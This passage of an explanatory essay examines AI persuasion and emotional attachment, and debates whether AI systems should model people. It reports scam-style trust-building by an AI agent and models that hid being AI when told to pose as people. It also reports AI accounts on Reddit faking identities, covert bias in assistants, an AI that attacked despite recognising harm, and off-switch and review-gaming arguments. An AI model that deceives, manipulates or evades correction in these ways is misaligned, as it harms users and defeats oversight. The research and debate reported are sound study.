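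The summary of Gausen's talk calls such patterns "addiction-like", but the paper describes them more cautiously. Larger doses of a drug usually deepen dependence, whereas in the trial the moderately friendly version had the strongest effects and the most effusive one put people off. The 23% also includes people whose feelings changed only slightly, since the researchers classified them by the direction of the change. And because everyone followed a fixed schedule, the trial could not show whether anyone would have used the chatbot too much.

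The finding about moderate friendliness matters because ordinary chatbots are roughly that friendly. The researchers scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking had risen by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale. On the trial's scale, where 0 was the unaltered Llama and 1 the most effusive version, the typical 2025 model scored 0.28. Attachment was strongest at 0.5, which newer models may have reached if the trend has continued.

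### Winning trust without much insight

Criminals already make money from attachment. In a romance-baiting scam, someone befriends or courts a stranger by text for weeks and then steers them into a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in such operations, many of them trafficking victims forced to take part. In one operation of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on finding targets and winning their trust. The researchers later added questions about AI, and all 34 insiders interviewed after that said their operations used ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate and polish messages and draft replies.

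The researchers then tested whether a language model could win someone's trust by itself. Twenty-two volunteers, mostly from a university community, exchanged WhatsApp messages for a week with two strangers they believed were human, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. One was an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, with software that added typos and pauses and split long messages into short bursts. The other was a person from the university who had trained for six hours in the scammers' methods. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

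The AI agent persuaded 46% of the volunteers (about ten people), while the human partners persuaded 18% (about four). Volunteers also reported more trust in the agent, especially emotional trust, and most sent it well over half of their messages.

The study included too few people for the exact percentages to mean much. The human partners were also weaker than a real gang, because they lacked months of practice and were doing this as part of their ordinary jobs. The agent recommended a productivity app while the humans recommended a puzzle app, and the volunteers might have found the productivity app more useful. The volunteers had no money to lose, so the study cannot show how many would have fallen for the investment.

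Still, the agent did well with very little understanding of anyone. It sometimes forgot a volunteer's name or introduced itself a second time, but the excuse "Sorry, I am so forgetful today" was enough. One volunteer described it as a very good listener who was interested in everything he had to say. Another called its company "almost addictive". A program can show the same interest in every message, while a human operator running dozens of chats gets tired or bored.

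The safeguards of the time failed in tests. When the researchers told models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to pose as a person, the models never disclosed that they were AI, however often a user asked. Three widely used content filters also failed to recognise any of 250 simulated romance scams, whose early messages look just like messages from a friend. OpenAI's filter flagged 47 of them, but for the wrong reasons, such as classifying an affectionate joke as harassment.

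### The money in keeping people talking

Honest companies can profit from attachment too. A subscriber who has grown fond of a chatbot is less likely to cancel. Advertising strengthens the incentive, because each extra conversation is another chance to show an advertisement, and whatever the user confides could help the company choose it. Volunteers in Kirk and colleagues' trial rated their comfort in sharing personal thoughts at an average of 68 on a 100-point scale, and higher with the friendly versions.

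OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, and Zoë Hitzig, an economist on its research staff, resigned over the plan. People had told ChatGPT about their health, relationships and religious beliefs, partly because they thought it had no agenda, and she feared that advertising would give OpenAI a growing reason to exploit what they had said. She did not think advertising was wrong in itself. OpenAI had promised to label the advertisements and keep them from influencing the chatbot's answers, but Hitzig expected commercial pressure to weaken those promises, as she thought it had at Facebook. Her argument is a prediction about incentives, not evidence that advertising has changed what ChatGPT tells anyone.

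The incentive to be friendly also depends on what a company measures. When people in the trial were asked what they thought after one conversation, the friendly versions did much better than the cold ones, but most of that advantage had gone a month later. A company that counts how many people come back might still prefer the friendly versions, because they left participants about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship.

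Attachment also gives a company more power over its customers, because the company can change the product whenever it likes. When the companion app Replika removed a feature for erotic roleplay, some users reacted as if they had lost a partner. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that their Reddit posts showed more sadness and more signs of poor mental health than posts about OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4 with GPT-5. In another study by the same researchers, Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than a favourite app, brand, car or game character. They expected to mourn only a beloved pet more. People who write on Reddit about a chatbot are probably more attached than most, but someone who expects to grieve for a product would find it hard to refuse a higher price.

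Only a small share of users may be this attached. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, so even 0.15% comes to about 1.2 million people.

### Were these users better off, or lonely already?

Many people use chatbots for comfort and would object to all this. A third of the participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial had used AI for companionship, social contact or emotional support in the previous year, mostly through general chatbots such as ChatGPT. Several earlier studies found that chatbots improved people's mood or made them less lonely. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports that people scored lower on a 16-item distress questionnaire a week after one session with a chatbot that helps users rethink their beliefs about a breakup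 than they did before it. Such a chatbot is very different from a companion app because it has a single purpose and the user can leave once that is achieved.

Kirk and colleagues' results support the critics only in part. Friendly chatbots slightly improved people's mood right after a conversation, though this effect faded too. After four weeks, friendliness had made no detectable difference to depression, anxiety, loneliness or general wellbeing. People who had talked about personal matters ended up in slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed policy. But they hadn't declined compared with people who had only one conversation, so the gap may reflect a missed benefit more than a harm.

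Heavy users may also have been lonely to begin with, which is a serious problem for studies that only observe people. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with vulnerable or attached users carried more risk, but that could be because people in trouble bring more troubling things to Claude. Such existing differences between users cannot explain the trial's results on attachment, because the researchers randomly assigned people to the friendly chatbot. So a chatbot's design can make ordinary people more attached to it, but four weeks of use has not made them measurably lonelier.

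The trial provides much weaker evidence about people in crisis or the effects of years of use. Families have sued chatbot companies over the deaths of young users, and a few such cases could easily go unnoticed in an average across 2,000 adults. Attachment can also do harm when the loneliness came first. The scam operations seek out lonely people because they are easier to manipulate.

### Where a better person model would matter

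Much of this harm requires hardly any understanding of the individual. A model can become sycophantic just because raters generally like praise, and a chatbot can seem attentive while knowing little about the user. Participants in the trial easily noticed when the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, but memory had almost no effect on how much they liked it or on their wellbeing. They even found the friendly versions more personalised without memory. A system that understood people deeply could still have a larger effect, since the memory in the trial consisted only of summaries written by another model.

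A better person model would help most with judging how far to go. The most effusive chatbot in the trial put people off, and a system that could tell how much warmth or praise each user would believe could avoid that mistake. It could also tell when someone was low enough to accept a bad offer. Scam bosses already value this skill. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that low-level workers hand a victim over to senior specialists when it is time to ask for money, because that stage requires reading emotions carefully and answering doubts quickly. A model that could do this as well as the specialists would let a gang automate that stage.

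In other cases, better understanding might protect the user. When Claude distorted someone's view of reality, it was most often about what another person was thinking. For instance, it might declare that an absent partner was clearly a narcissist. A model that understood people better would recognise that it had heard only one side, from someone who was hurt and wanted support. But if its developer still rewarded agreement, it might agree anyway.

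## The case that the danger is overstated

Scammers already use chatbots to win people's trust one at a time, but some researchers doubt that AI systems will gain the sweeping influence that Kosinski and Linch fear. These sceptics mostly accept that models argue well. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that models changed more minds than professional canvassers and champion debaters did. But the participants in such experiments had agreed to listen, unlike most people outside them.

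Felix Simon (2026), who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*. He thinks it is difficult to get someone's attention and harder still to change a view they already hold. He means persuasion in the narrow sense of giving people reasons, so his argument applies less well to scams and emotional pressure.

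Tadepalli points out that every campaign and intelligence agency in the world can use the kind of model that wins these experiments. If the models are as powerful as the experiments suggest, elections and social media should show some sign of it, and Tadepalli finds almost none.

### Few people start the conversation

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) splits persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. The effect on a population is roughly the share of people who receive the message multiplied by how far it moves each of them.

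Suppose a conversation with a chatbot moves people's opinion by 5 points on a 100-point scale, and 1% of voters have that conversation. The average opinion among all voters then moves by

0.01 × 5 = 0.05 points

A better persuader could not do much about this. Even if it moved everyone it spoke to from total opposition to total support, the average would shift by only 1 point, because 99% of voters would never have heard it.

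Only 73 of 8,000 people (0.9%) were willing to talk politics with an AI, according to Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese account of a news feature in the journal Science. In the experiments that made models look so persuasive, researchers usually paid people to talk. Simon describes one with more than 42,000 British participants, in which a conversation moved opinion by about 10 points on average. The longest and most informative conversations worked best, but the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says it is unclear whether people would hold such conversations outside a study.

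Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter, including the cost of reaching people, costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot and $100 by ordinary methods. However, *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that they also found ordinary methods currently scale better. A well-funded campaign using chatbots might run out of willing listeners before it runs out of money.

### Why listeners are hard to fool

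The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much less gullible than most of us think. He reasons that if listening to others had usually left people worse off, they would have stopped listening, and human communication would have collapsed. So people must have evolved ways to check what others tell them. They compare it with what they already believe, weigh the arguments, and consider whether the speaker is competent and shares their interests. When these checks give no clear answer, people tend to keep the view they had.

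Many people believe strange things, but Mercier thinks they are most careless about beliefs that have little effect on their own lives. In 2016, a rumour spread that a child abuse ring was operating out of a pizzeria in Washington. One man went there with a gun to free the children. Most of the others who said they believed the rumour did nothing or left the restaurant a bad review, whereas people who were convinced that children were being tortured nearby would do more.

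Mercier's argument explains why a chatbot would struggle to talk a landlord into supporting rent control, or a lifelong party member into voting for the other side. The landlord has money at stake, and the party member's friends, habits and sense of who she is tie her to her party. A few good paragraphs would do little to overcome any of these. Binder's honest deals would get around this, because they offer people something they already want.

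This argument describes what usually happens, though, and there are exceptions, such as victims of romance scams, who lose savings that matter a great deal to them. The argument also applies better to strangers than to advisers. The politician in the LessWrong post believed the lie about his adviser because the AI system had been right before, and checking a source's track record is the kind of check that Mercier describes.

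Rival messages weaken persuasion further. If one campaign's chatbot moves 1% of voters 5 points to the left, and the other side's moves a similar group 5 points to the right, the average stays the same. This protection requires both sides to have similar access to people. If a company secretly biased its own chatbot, users would see no opposing message in the conversation.

Any effect that remains may then fade. In a side experiment in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), a chatbot that spoke well of social media made people's views of it more positive, but about 40% of the effect had gone three weeks later. If the 5-point shift faded by the same proportion before polling day, the average shift would shrink from 0.05 points to 0.03. Some effects last longer. Linch cites a 2024 experiment in which talking to GPT-4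 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and the reduction was still there two months later.

### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

A company that runs a popular chatbot already has an audience, because its users come back every day. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began to bring up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked it about baseball or sinus treatments. That was easy to notice, but Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla wanted to know what a company could achieve if it were more careful. Their main experiment is the sceptics' best evidence.

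The researchers built their own chatbot platform and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida or South Dakota, who spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, some of them had an assistant with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody, but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The others had an ordinary assistant. At the end, some of this second group had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

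The eight weeks of secret argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers differ). The one open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers estimated that the open conversation would have shifted a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points. The secret argument would have shifted it by 1 point, which is too small to distinguish from no effect in a study of this size.

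The gap arose partly because many people never came across the subject. The researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week, but after five weeks only a third of those with the biased assistant had come across it. The team then added economic news and suggested topics to the platform, but 40% still never came across it.

Having the biased assistant made people 51 percentage points more likely to hear the argument it was supposed to make. Dividing the overall effect by this figure gives an estimate of the effect on people who heard the argument because of the secret instructions:

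0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07

This is still only about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. So the difficulty of raising the subject halved the effect, but something else reduced it about fivefold.

One likely reason is that a passing remark is a weak argument. In a typical conversation where the assistant raised basic income, it said about 54 words on the subject, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Repeating such remarks didn't seem to help. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings heard the argument more than twice as often as those with the fewest, but their views didn't shift any more.

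Another possible reason is that the secret argument's effect had faded. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect straight away, but some people had heard the secret argument weeks before the final survey. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the 24 hours before that survey, the estimated effect of hearing the argument was 0.14, twice the overall figure. These people may have differed from the rest in other ways, so this is only weak evidence of fading.

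The experiment gives less support to the idea that distrust protects people. Participants who used the biased assistant were slightly more likely to think it was biased, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But those in the open conversation clearly saw that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and it persuaded them anyway. Noticing the attempt may protect people more when they can end the conversation without losing a payment.

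A determined company could probably do better than Velez and colleagues did. They changed only the assistant's instructions, which told it to hold back to avoid suspicion, whereas a company could train a model to be persuasive. But they chose basic income partly because few Americans have firm views on it. Opinions on abortion would be harder to shift, and abortion accounts for only 0.04% of conversations on the platform. Even in late September 2026, weeks before national elections, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting.

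### What happened in the 2026 elections

The US midterm elections in November 2026 tested AI campaigning on voters who were not being paid to listen. Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements, 90% of them from Republican-affiliated groups, according to Deck (2026) in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. The Republicans lost heavily. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, notes that James Talarico, one of the candidates who appeared most often in AI-made fakes, won his Senate race in Texas.

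This is weaker evidence than it looks. Nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without the advertisements, and parties lose midterms for many reasons. An advertisement made by AI also can't answer a voter's objections, and in the large British experiment that Simon describes, conversations were 41% to 52% more effective than single written messages.

Chatbots that exchange text messages with voters are more like the experiments. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes how Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, used them so that more voters would feel heard, though he was "personally pretty against AI". These chatbots can hold thousands of conversations a day, but in one campaign, Tadepalli reports, only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and only 10% to 20% of those kept the conversation going for an hour or more. So at most 0.34% of the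 targeted voters had a long conversation. If each of them had moved by 10 points, those conversations would have moved the average among the targeted voters by at most 0.034 points.

Those figures can't show that a human would have done better, since voters may ignore volunteers' messages just as often. An hour is also far longer than most people would give a canvasser at the door. The chatbot seems to have held a few people's attention remarkably well, though nearly everyone else ignored it.

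Tadepalli also compares the results with the polls. If AI messages had changed many minds late in the campaign, the Republicans, who paid for most of the advertisements, should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. A large late swing caused by AI therefore looks unlikely, but a half-point swing could have gone undetected because the polling error was so much larger.

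Specialists have not settled the question either. Several of them met in Washington just before the election, and *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026), an account of that meeting, still lists the technology's effectiveness as an open question. Campaigns are using chatbots more, and Bayar (2026), in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*, worries that they will give voters false information or make promises the candidate never approved, neither of which requires special skill at persuasion.

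### Fake reporters and fake followers

Foreign governments have fewer scruples than most campaigns, but they don't seem to have done much better. Since 2024, OpenAI has reported on Russian, Chinese and Iranian groups that used ChatGPT to try to influence people abroad. Tadepalli notes that none of the five operations in OpenAI's first report scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such efforts spread. Many operations used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

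A more recent operation got further. Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that, in October 2026, OpenAI said it had stopped an Iranian attempt to place almost 100 invented news stories, by seven imaginary reporters, in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Legitimate outlets published some of them. The operators only had to fool an editor to overcome both limited reach and readers' distrust, because the outlet already had an audience that trusted it. It is not known whether the stories changed any reader's mind.

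These reports can describe only the operations OpenAI catches, and an operation that attracts no readers and replies to itself is probably easier to catch than an effective one.

### The Reddit experiment

In October, Linch estimated that AI systems fall between the median person and the median professional. The experiments alone would put AI at or above the level of professionals, but Linch gave more weight to this record. AI's reach and effects in the world looked much smaller than the experiments implied, partly because trades that depend on persuasion had not adopted it heavily.

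Some of Linch's evidence weakens the case that the danger is overstated. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. The accounts, which used GPT-4o, ranked at about the 98th percentile of the forum's users for changing people's minds. The AI posed as a rape victim, a counsellor specialising in abuse, and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

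The people on the other side were unpaid and were defending opinions they had chosen to post. The lies also suggest that an AI can easily get around distrust of machines by pretending to be a person with relevant experience. But everyone who posts an opinion on that forum has asked to hear the case against it, so the experiment doesn't address the problem of reaching people who haven't asked. Outsiders can't check the result either. According to *Weekly Roundup (30 April, 2025)* (2025), after Reddit threatened legal action, the early summary disappeared from the internet and the university said it would not publish the findings.

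OpenAI had tested the same model on the same kind of argument and put it at only about the 78th percentile. Linch takes the difference as a sign that ordinary experiments don't elicit the full ability a model can show with the right prompting, training or tools. Researchers who follow ethical rules generally can't let a model pose as a rape victim, but a criminal or a misaligned system could. The difference between the percentiles is only a rough measure of this problem, because OpenAI had contractors rate how good the arguments were, whereas the Zurich team counted how often real users changed their minds.

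People may also be slow to use what models can already do. Deck puts the 2026 spending on AI-generated advertisements at more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, so campaigns spent less than about $63,000 in 2024. The 2026 midterms were practically their first attempt, and Republican strategists said afterwards that campaigns were still learning. This explanation will become less convincing with each election. It also doesn't fit every trade, since the scam operations Gressel and colleagues studied used ChatGPT every day. Tadepalli looked only at politics and social media, so the record would not have included this kind of private persuasion.

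### How much the missing evidence proves

Failing to find something is strong evidence against it only if it would have been easy to see. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that AI systems already have a certain kind of influence. If observers would have noticed that influence 90% of the time, and they have noticed nothing, the chance falls to

0.1 / (0.1 + 1) ≈ 9%

But if they would have noticed it only 10% of the time, the chance falls just to

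0.9 / (0.9 + 1) ≈ 47%

An AI system that swung a national election by ten points would be hard to overlook. Campaigns had the money and motive to try, and pollsters studied the results closely. Tadepalli's record is therefore strong evidence that nobody can yet buy mass political persuasion on that scale. It is much weaker evidence against a half-point swing, and almost no evidence on whether an AI system could talk one minister or chief executive into a bad decision, because that would not show up in polls.

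The reach calculation doesn't help much with the minister either. It weights everyone's opinion equally, which makes sense for an election but not for a coup. A minister who asks an AI system for advice every morning also gives it the attention that Simon thinks is so hard to win.

Linch and the sceptics disagree less about current AI than their titles suggest. They are further apart on whether future models will overcome these obstacles. Linch defines persuasion broadly to include capturing attention and building relationships, so a system that was superhuman in this sense would be good at what campaign chatbots now do badly.

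Tadepalli sees persuasion as a test of whether AI's progress on tasks with checkable answers will carry over to vaguer ones. So far models have become very good at arguing with people who are already listening, but much less good at getting people to listen. But getting a voter to answer a text message is a checkable task, because a developer can count the replies within a day and train the next version on the messages that worked.

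## Whether AI systems should model people at all

A developer who rewards a chatbot for every message that gets a reply will end up teaching it more about people. Some researchers would welcome that knowledge if developers used it well, because they think an AI system cannot serve people without understanding them. Others have argued that the safest advanced AI would know as little about people as possible.

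### A machine with a reason to ask

Developers have traditionally given machines a fixed goal and left them to work out how to achieve it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks this is a mistake. People can rarely write down everything they care about, and a capable machine with an incomplete goal would have reason to resist anyone who tried to correct it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell proposes that a machine's only goal should be to satisfy human preferences. It should start out uncertain what those preferences are, and learn about them from how people behave.

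Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through one of Russell's examples. An AI assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as Rob knows, the hotel's value to her could be anything from −40 to 60, with every value equally likely, and not booking is worth 0. The average is 10, so booking beats doing nothing. But Rob can also ask Alice first. There is a 60% chance that she will say yes, and the hotel is then worth 30 to her on average. If she says no, nothing happens. Asking is therefore worth

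0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18

This is 8 more than booking outright, because asking avoids the bookings Alice would hate. The same reasoning applies to an off switch. If Rob's only goal is Alice's good, her reaching for the switch is evidence that Rob is doing something bad for her. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proves that such a machine never gains by disabling the switch, as long as the person correctly judges what is good for her.

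Knowing Alice better weakens this protection. Suppose Rob has learned enough about her to be 90% sure she would like the hotel, and now puts its value to her anywhere from −10 to 90. Booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so Rob still asks, but gains only half a point. If Alice gave the wrong answer 2% of the time, asking would be worth about 39.7, and Rob would do better to book without telling her.

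Sometimes a machine is right not to let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. But a system that understood people better than they understand themselves might conclude that adults should not have one either. This is a serious problem for Russell's proposal, because the machine's deference depends on its uncertainty about what people want, and it is designed to keep reducing that uncertainty.

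The proof also depends on other assumptions. Neth argues that a machine designed to pay special attention to the worst case might prefer not to learn what Alice thinks, since her answer could mislead it. *Will an AI with Private Information Allow Itself to Be Switched Off?* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-wrote, found that the result can fail when the AI knows things the person does not.

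Russell's machine would have to understand how people think as well as what they want. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) gives the example of a chess player who makes a losing move. A machine that assumed people always act sensibly would conclude that the player wanted to lose. To avoid this error, it would need to know how people make mistakes.

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, tried the approach in a version of the building game Minecraft. An assistant helped someone build a house without seeing the plan, which could be any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible structures, so it had to infer the plan from what the builder did. When it made the walls too tall and the builder broke one block, it worked out the right height and removed the other extra blocks itself. With its help, a simulated builder placed or broke 158 blocks on average instead of 200, and the pair completed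 more of the house. Human players also needed fewer actions, and rated the assistant nearly as helpful as a human expert.

The assistant could do this only because the researchers had also built a model that predicted what a human builder would do next. In training, they knew the plan for every house, so they could score the assistant on whether it had helped. That would be hard to reproduce outside a game, because nobody has such a plan for a person's life.

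Russell worries that a machine might gradually change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. An assistant could satisfy Alice every time by teaching her to love whichever hotel had rooms free. Russell thinks the programs that choose what people see on social media already do something similar, by making users' clicks more predictable.

### Learning what each person wants

Most chatbots learn from many people's combined ratings. If 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% like careful qualifications, the training favours directness, and the 40% get a chatbot that suits them badly. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that models should learn each user's preferences instead. A beginner and an expert need different explanations of the same thing, as do a patient and a doctor. The paper cites results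 from LaMP, a set of tests for personalised language models, on which these models did 15% to 30% better than ordinary ones.

Gârbacea concedes that modelling people would make manipulation easier. A system that models a user's values, biases and emotional weak points could identify the appeal that the user would find hardest to resist. It could also slowly shift the user's preferences towards whatever its owner sells, while appearing to serve them.

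One of Gârbacea's replies is that training on averages also manipulates people, by pushing everyone towards the majority's tastes. This stretches the meaning of "manipulation" too far, because an answer that suits the average user may serve a particular user badly, but it doesn't deceive her or exploit her weaknesses.

The better reply is a proposal to limit what models may adapt. They could freely adjust their tone, length and level of difficulty to the user, but would need safeguards on sensitive subjects and could never adjust the facts. Users could inspect, correct and delete what a model had learned about them. These limits would stop a chatbot from telling a user a falsehood to please him, but would do less to stop it from misleading him with carefully chosen true statements. Adjusting its tone would also still involve learning about him, for example that he is anxious and needs gentle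 explanations.

### What it took to change believers' minds

The best-known evidence that understanding can help people comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). The researchers asked 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory to describe it and explain why they found it convincing. GPT-4 Turbo then discussed those reasons with them. This is the experiment Linch cites, and it reduced belief by 20% for at least two months. The conversations also weakened belief in conspiracy theories they had not covered. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims as true and none as false.

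This could have happened because the model gave people good evidence, because they trusted a machine to be neutral, or because it made them feel understood. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested these explanations in *Just the Facts* by changing one feature at a time, in two experiments with 2,193 American adults. They told some participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, and presented the conversation to others as a debate. In other variations, they had the AI inform people instead of persuading them, roughly halved the length of its answers, or replaced the conversation with a single message. The effect persisted under all these conditions. It shrank substantially only when the researchers told the AI to persuade people without evidence or arguments.

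So much of the effect came from the facts. The experiments provide less evidence about tailoring, because none of the versions removed it. Even the single message answered the reasons each believer had given, so nobody knows how well a general list of facts would have worked. But tailoring was not enough by itself, because the version without facts could also respond to each believer and did much worse.

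The model also needed to know very little about the believer beyond what he believed and why, which he had just typed in. It had extensive knowledge of the subject, which few human debunkers could match across every theory a believer might name. Costello and colleagues suggest that people might be similarly effective if they could supply comparable evidence. The studies therefore support building systems that can follow someone's reasoning, but give little support to building detailed profiles of users.

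### The case for leaving people out

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant urged AI safety researchers to put more work into advanced AI that models people as little as possible, though they did not claim to have settled the matter. Kumar worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Garrabrant at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI.

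Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument is that human review of an AI's work is less reliable when the AI understands people. Suppose a city asks an AI to design its transport system, and human experts review the result. If the AI knows a lot about transport and nothing about people, a design that looks good to the experts probably is good. If it also knows what experts like to see, the design may only look good to them. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this with a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers instead of the subject, which makes a high mark weaker evidence that the student knows the subject.

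Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose half of an AI's designs are good, and the reviewers approve 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. The chance that an approved design is good is

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) ≈ 82%

If the AI learns enough about the reviewers to get 80% of its bad designs approved, the chance falls to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53%

The review has become nearly useless, though the reviewers are just as careful as before.

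Kumar and Garrabrant also worried about programming errors. A mistake that reversed the goal of a puzzle-solving AI would make it bad at puzzles, but the same mistake in an AI that had learned human preferences in detail would make it pursue what people most want to avoid. An AI that went wrong in some other way could use its knowledge of people to predict which of its actions they would overlook. And if an AI cared about human values, criminals or hostile governments could coerce it by threatening those values.

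Kumar and Garrabrant's last two reasons are more speculative. A sufficiently detailed model of a person might be able to suffer, so running it could be cruel. Since people pursue goals, a system that predicts people closely might also develop parts that pursue goals of their own, though Kumar and Garrabrant thought that modelling people would increase this risk only slightly.

Building AI systems that don't model people would be difficult, as those who proposed it admitted. Even a task such as designing a transport system contains information about what people need, and puzzles reveal something about whoever designed them. It is also unclear how an AI that could only prove theorems or design tiny machines would lead to a future that people want.

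### Shah's objections

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, discussed the proposal with Garrabrant in 2021. Shah agreed that a system that models people is closer to manipulating them, but thought that developers could make AI much safer by examining and correcting its reasoning as well as its results. A system that learns from these corrections also learns about the people making them, so Shah thought that avoiding models of people would mean giving up a kind of oversight that is more valuable than the protection gained.

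He also thought that many useful tasks require knowledge of people, and that it is far easier to learn reasoning from humans than to discover it from scratch. A system that started out ignorant of people also might not stay that way. If it were very capable and had goals of its own, it might seek more resources, notice that people controlled them, and quickly learn whatever it needed to know.

Garrabrant replied that the two approaches carry different risks. Human oversight may fail to catch manipulation, while an AI that has learned to reason without human guidance may be very hard to understand. He was not confident that avoiding human models was safer, but hardly anyone was working on it, and he was not satisfied with any existing plan. His main reason for interest had also changed since 2019. He now thought it would be much easier to tell whether an AI was thinking about physics or about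 people than whether it was thinking about people to help or manipulate them.

Shah still thought that the approach with human oversight was at least a hundred times more likely to work. That is a guess, but events since have supported his doubt that developers would build advanced AI without human models. Kumar and Garrabrant had written that an AI trained in a computer-generated world would be much less likely to develop such models than one trained on human text and video. They thought developers should decide early which kind to build. The companies behind today's leading systems chose to train them on human text, so the systems learned about people along with other subjects.

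Removing knowledge of people from an AI system would be harder than removing instructions for making a poison, because nearly everything people write contains some of it. Even a physics textbook reflects what its author expects students to find confusing. Developers can still follow a more modest part of the proposal, which Shah also supported, by directing AI towards work such as physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, can predict the shapes of proteins without any information about what people want.

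The argument about checking has also held up, and Russell's side makes a version of it. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that training on human ratings can reward deception, because raters sometimes approve of answers that don't help them. Both sides think that an AI trained to win approval may learn to look helpful instead of being helpful. To prevent this, Kumar and Garrabrant would keep the AI from learning what people approve of, while Russell would give it a different goal.

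### Knowing what people want and caring about it

Russell's proposal can work only if the machine has that goal. Rob can learn what Alice wants without having a reason to provide it. Suppose Rob earns a commission worth 5 points on every booking and gives no weight to Alice's enjoyment. Booking outright is now worth 5 points to Rob, and asking is worth only 0.6 × 5 = 3, because Alice might refuse. So Rob books without asking, although it knows as much about her as before. If it then learned for certain that she would hate the hotel, it would have even less reason to ask.

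A system that chooses what to say to someone can be described in the same way. For each possible message, it adds up

chance of each response × value of that response

The person model estimates how likely someone is to respond in a given way, and the system's goal determines the value of that response. More data about people can make the estimates more accurate without changing the values. The same person model could therefore help a doctor's assistant persuade a patient to take his medicine or help a scammer persuade him to transfer his savings.

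A real system can recognize that an action would harm people and still take it, even without calculating anything so neatly. When asked in replays of its hacking exercise, Mythos 5 often recognized that an attack would harm real people, but it attacked anyway.

An AI system that cares about people also needs to understand them. A well-meaning assistant that took a chess player's blunder for a wish to lose might help him lose again. This is the strongest reason to let AI systems model people, but it applies only to systems that already have the right goal, which is hard to check. Developers can test a person model by comparing its predictions with what people do, but this does not reveal the system's goal. If the Rob that works on commission expected Alice to switch it off after an unwanted booking, it would ask her first, just as a Rob that cared about her would. Understanding her better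 would also help it tell when she was not going to check.

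## Whether models pass tests of reading other minds

An assistant that books hotels for Alice has to work out what she believes as well as what she wants, whether or not it is honest with her. Since the 1980s, psychologists have used false-belief tasks to test whether children can work out what others believe. Ever since Kosinski published his results with language models, researchers have argued about what those results show.

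### Popcorn in a chocolate bag

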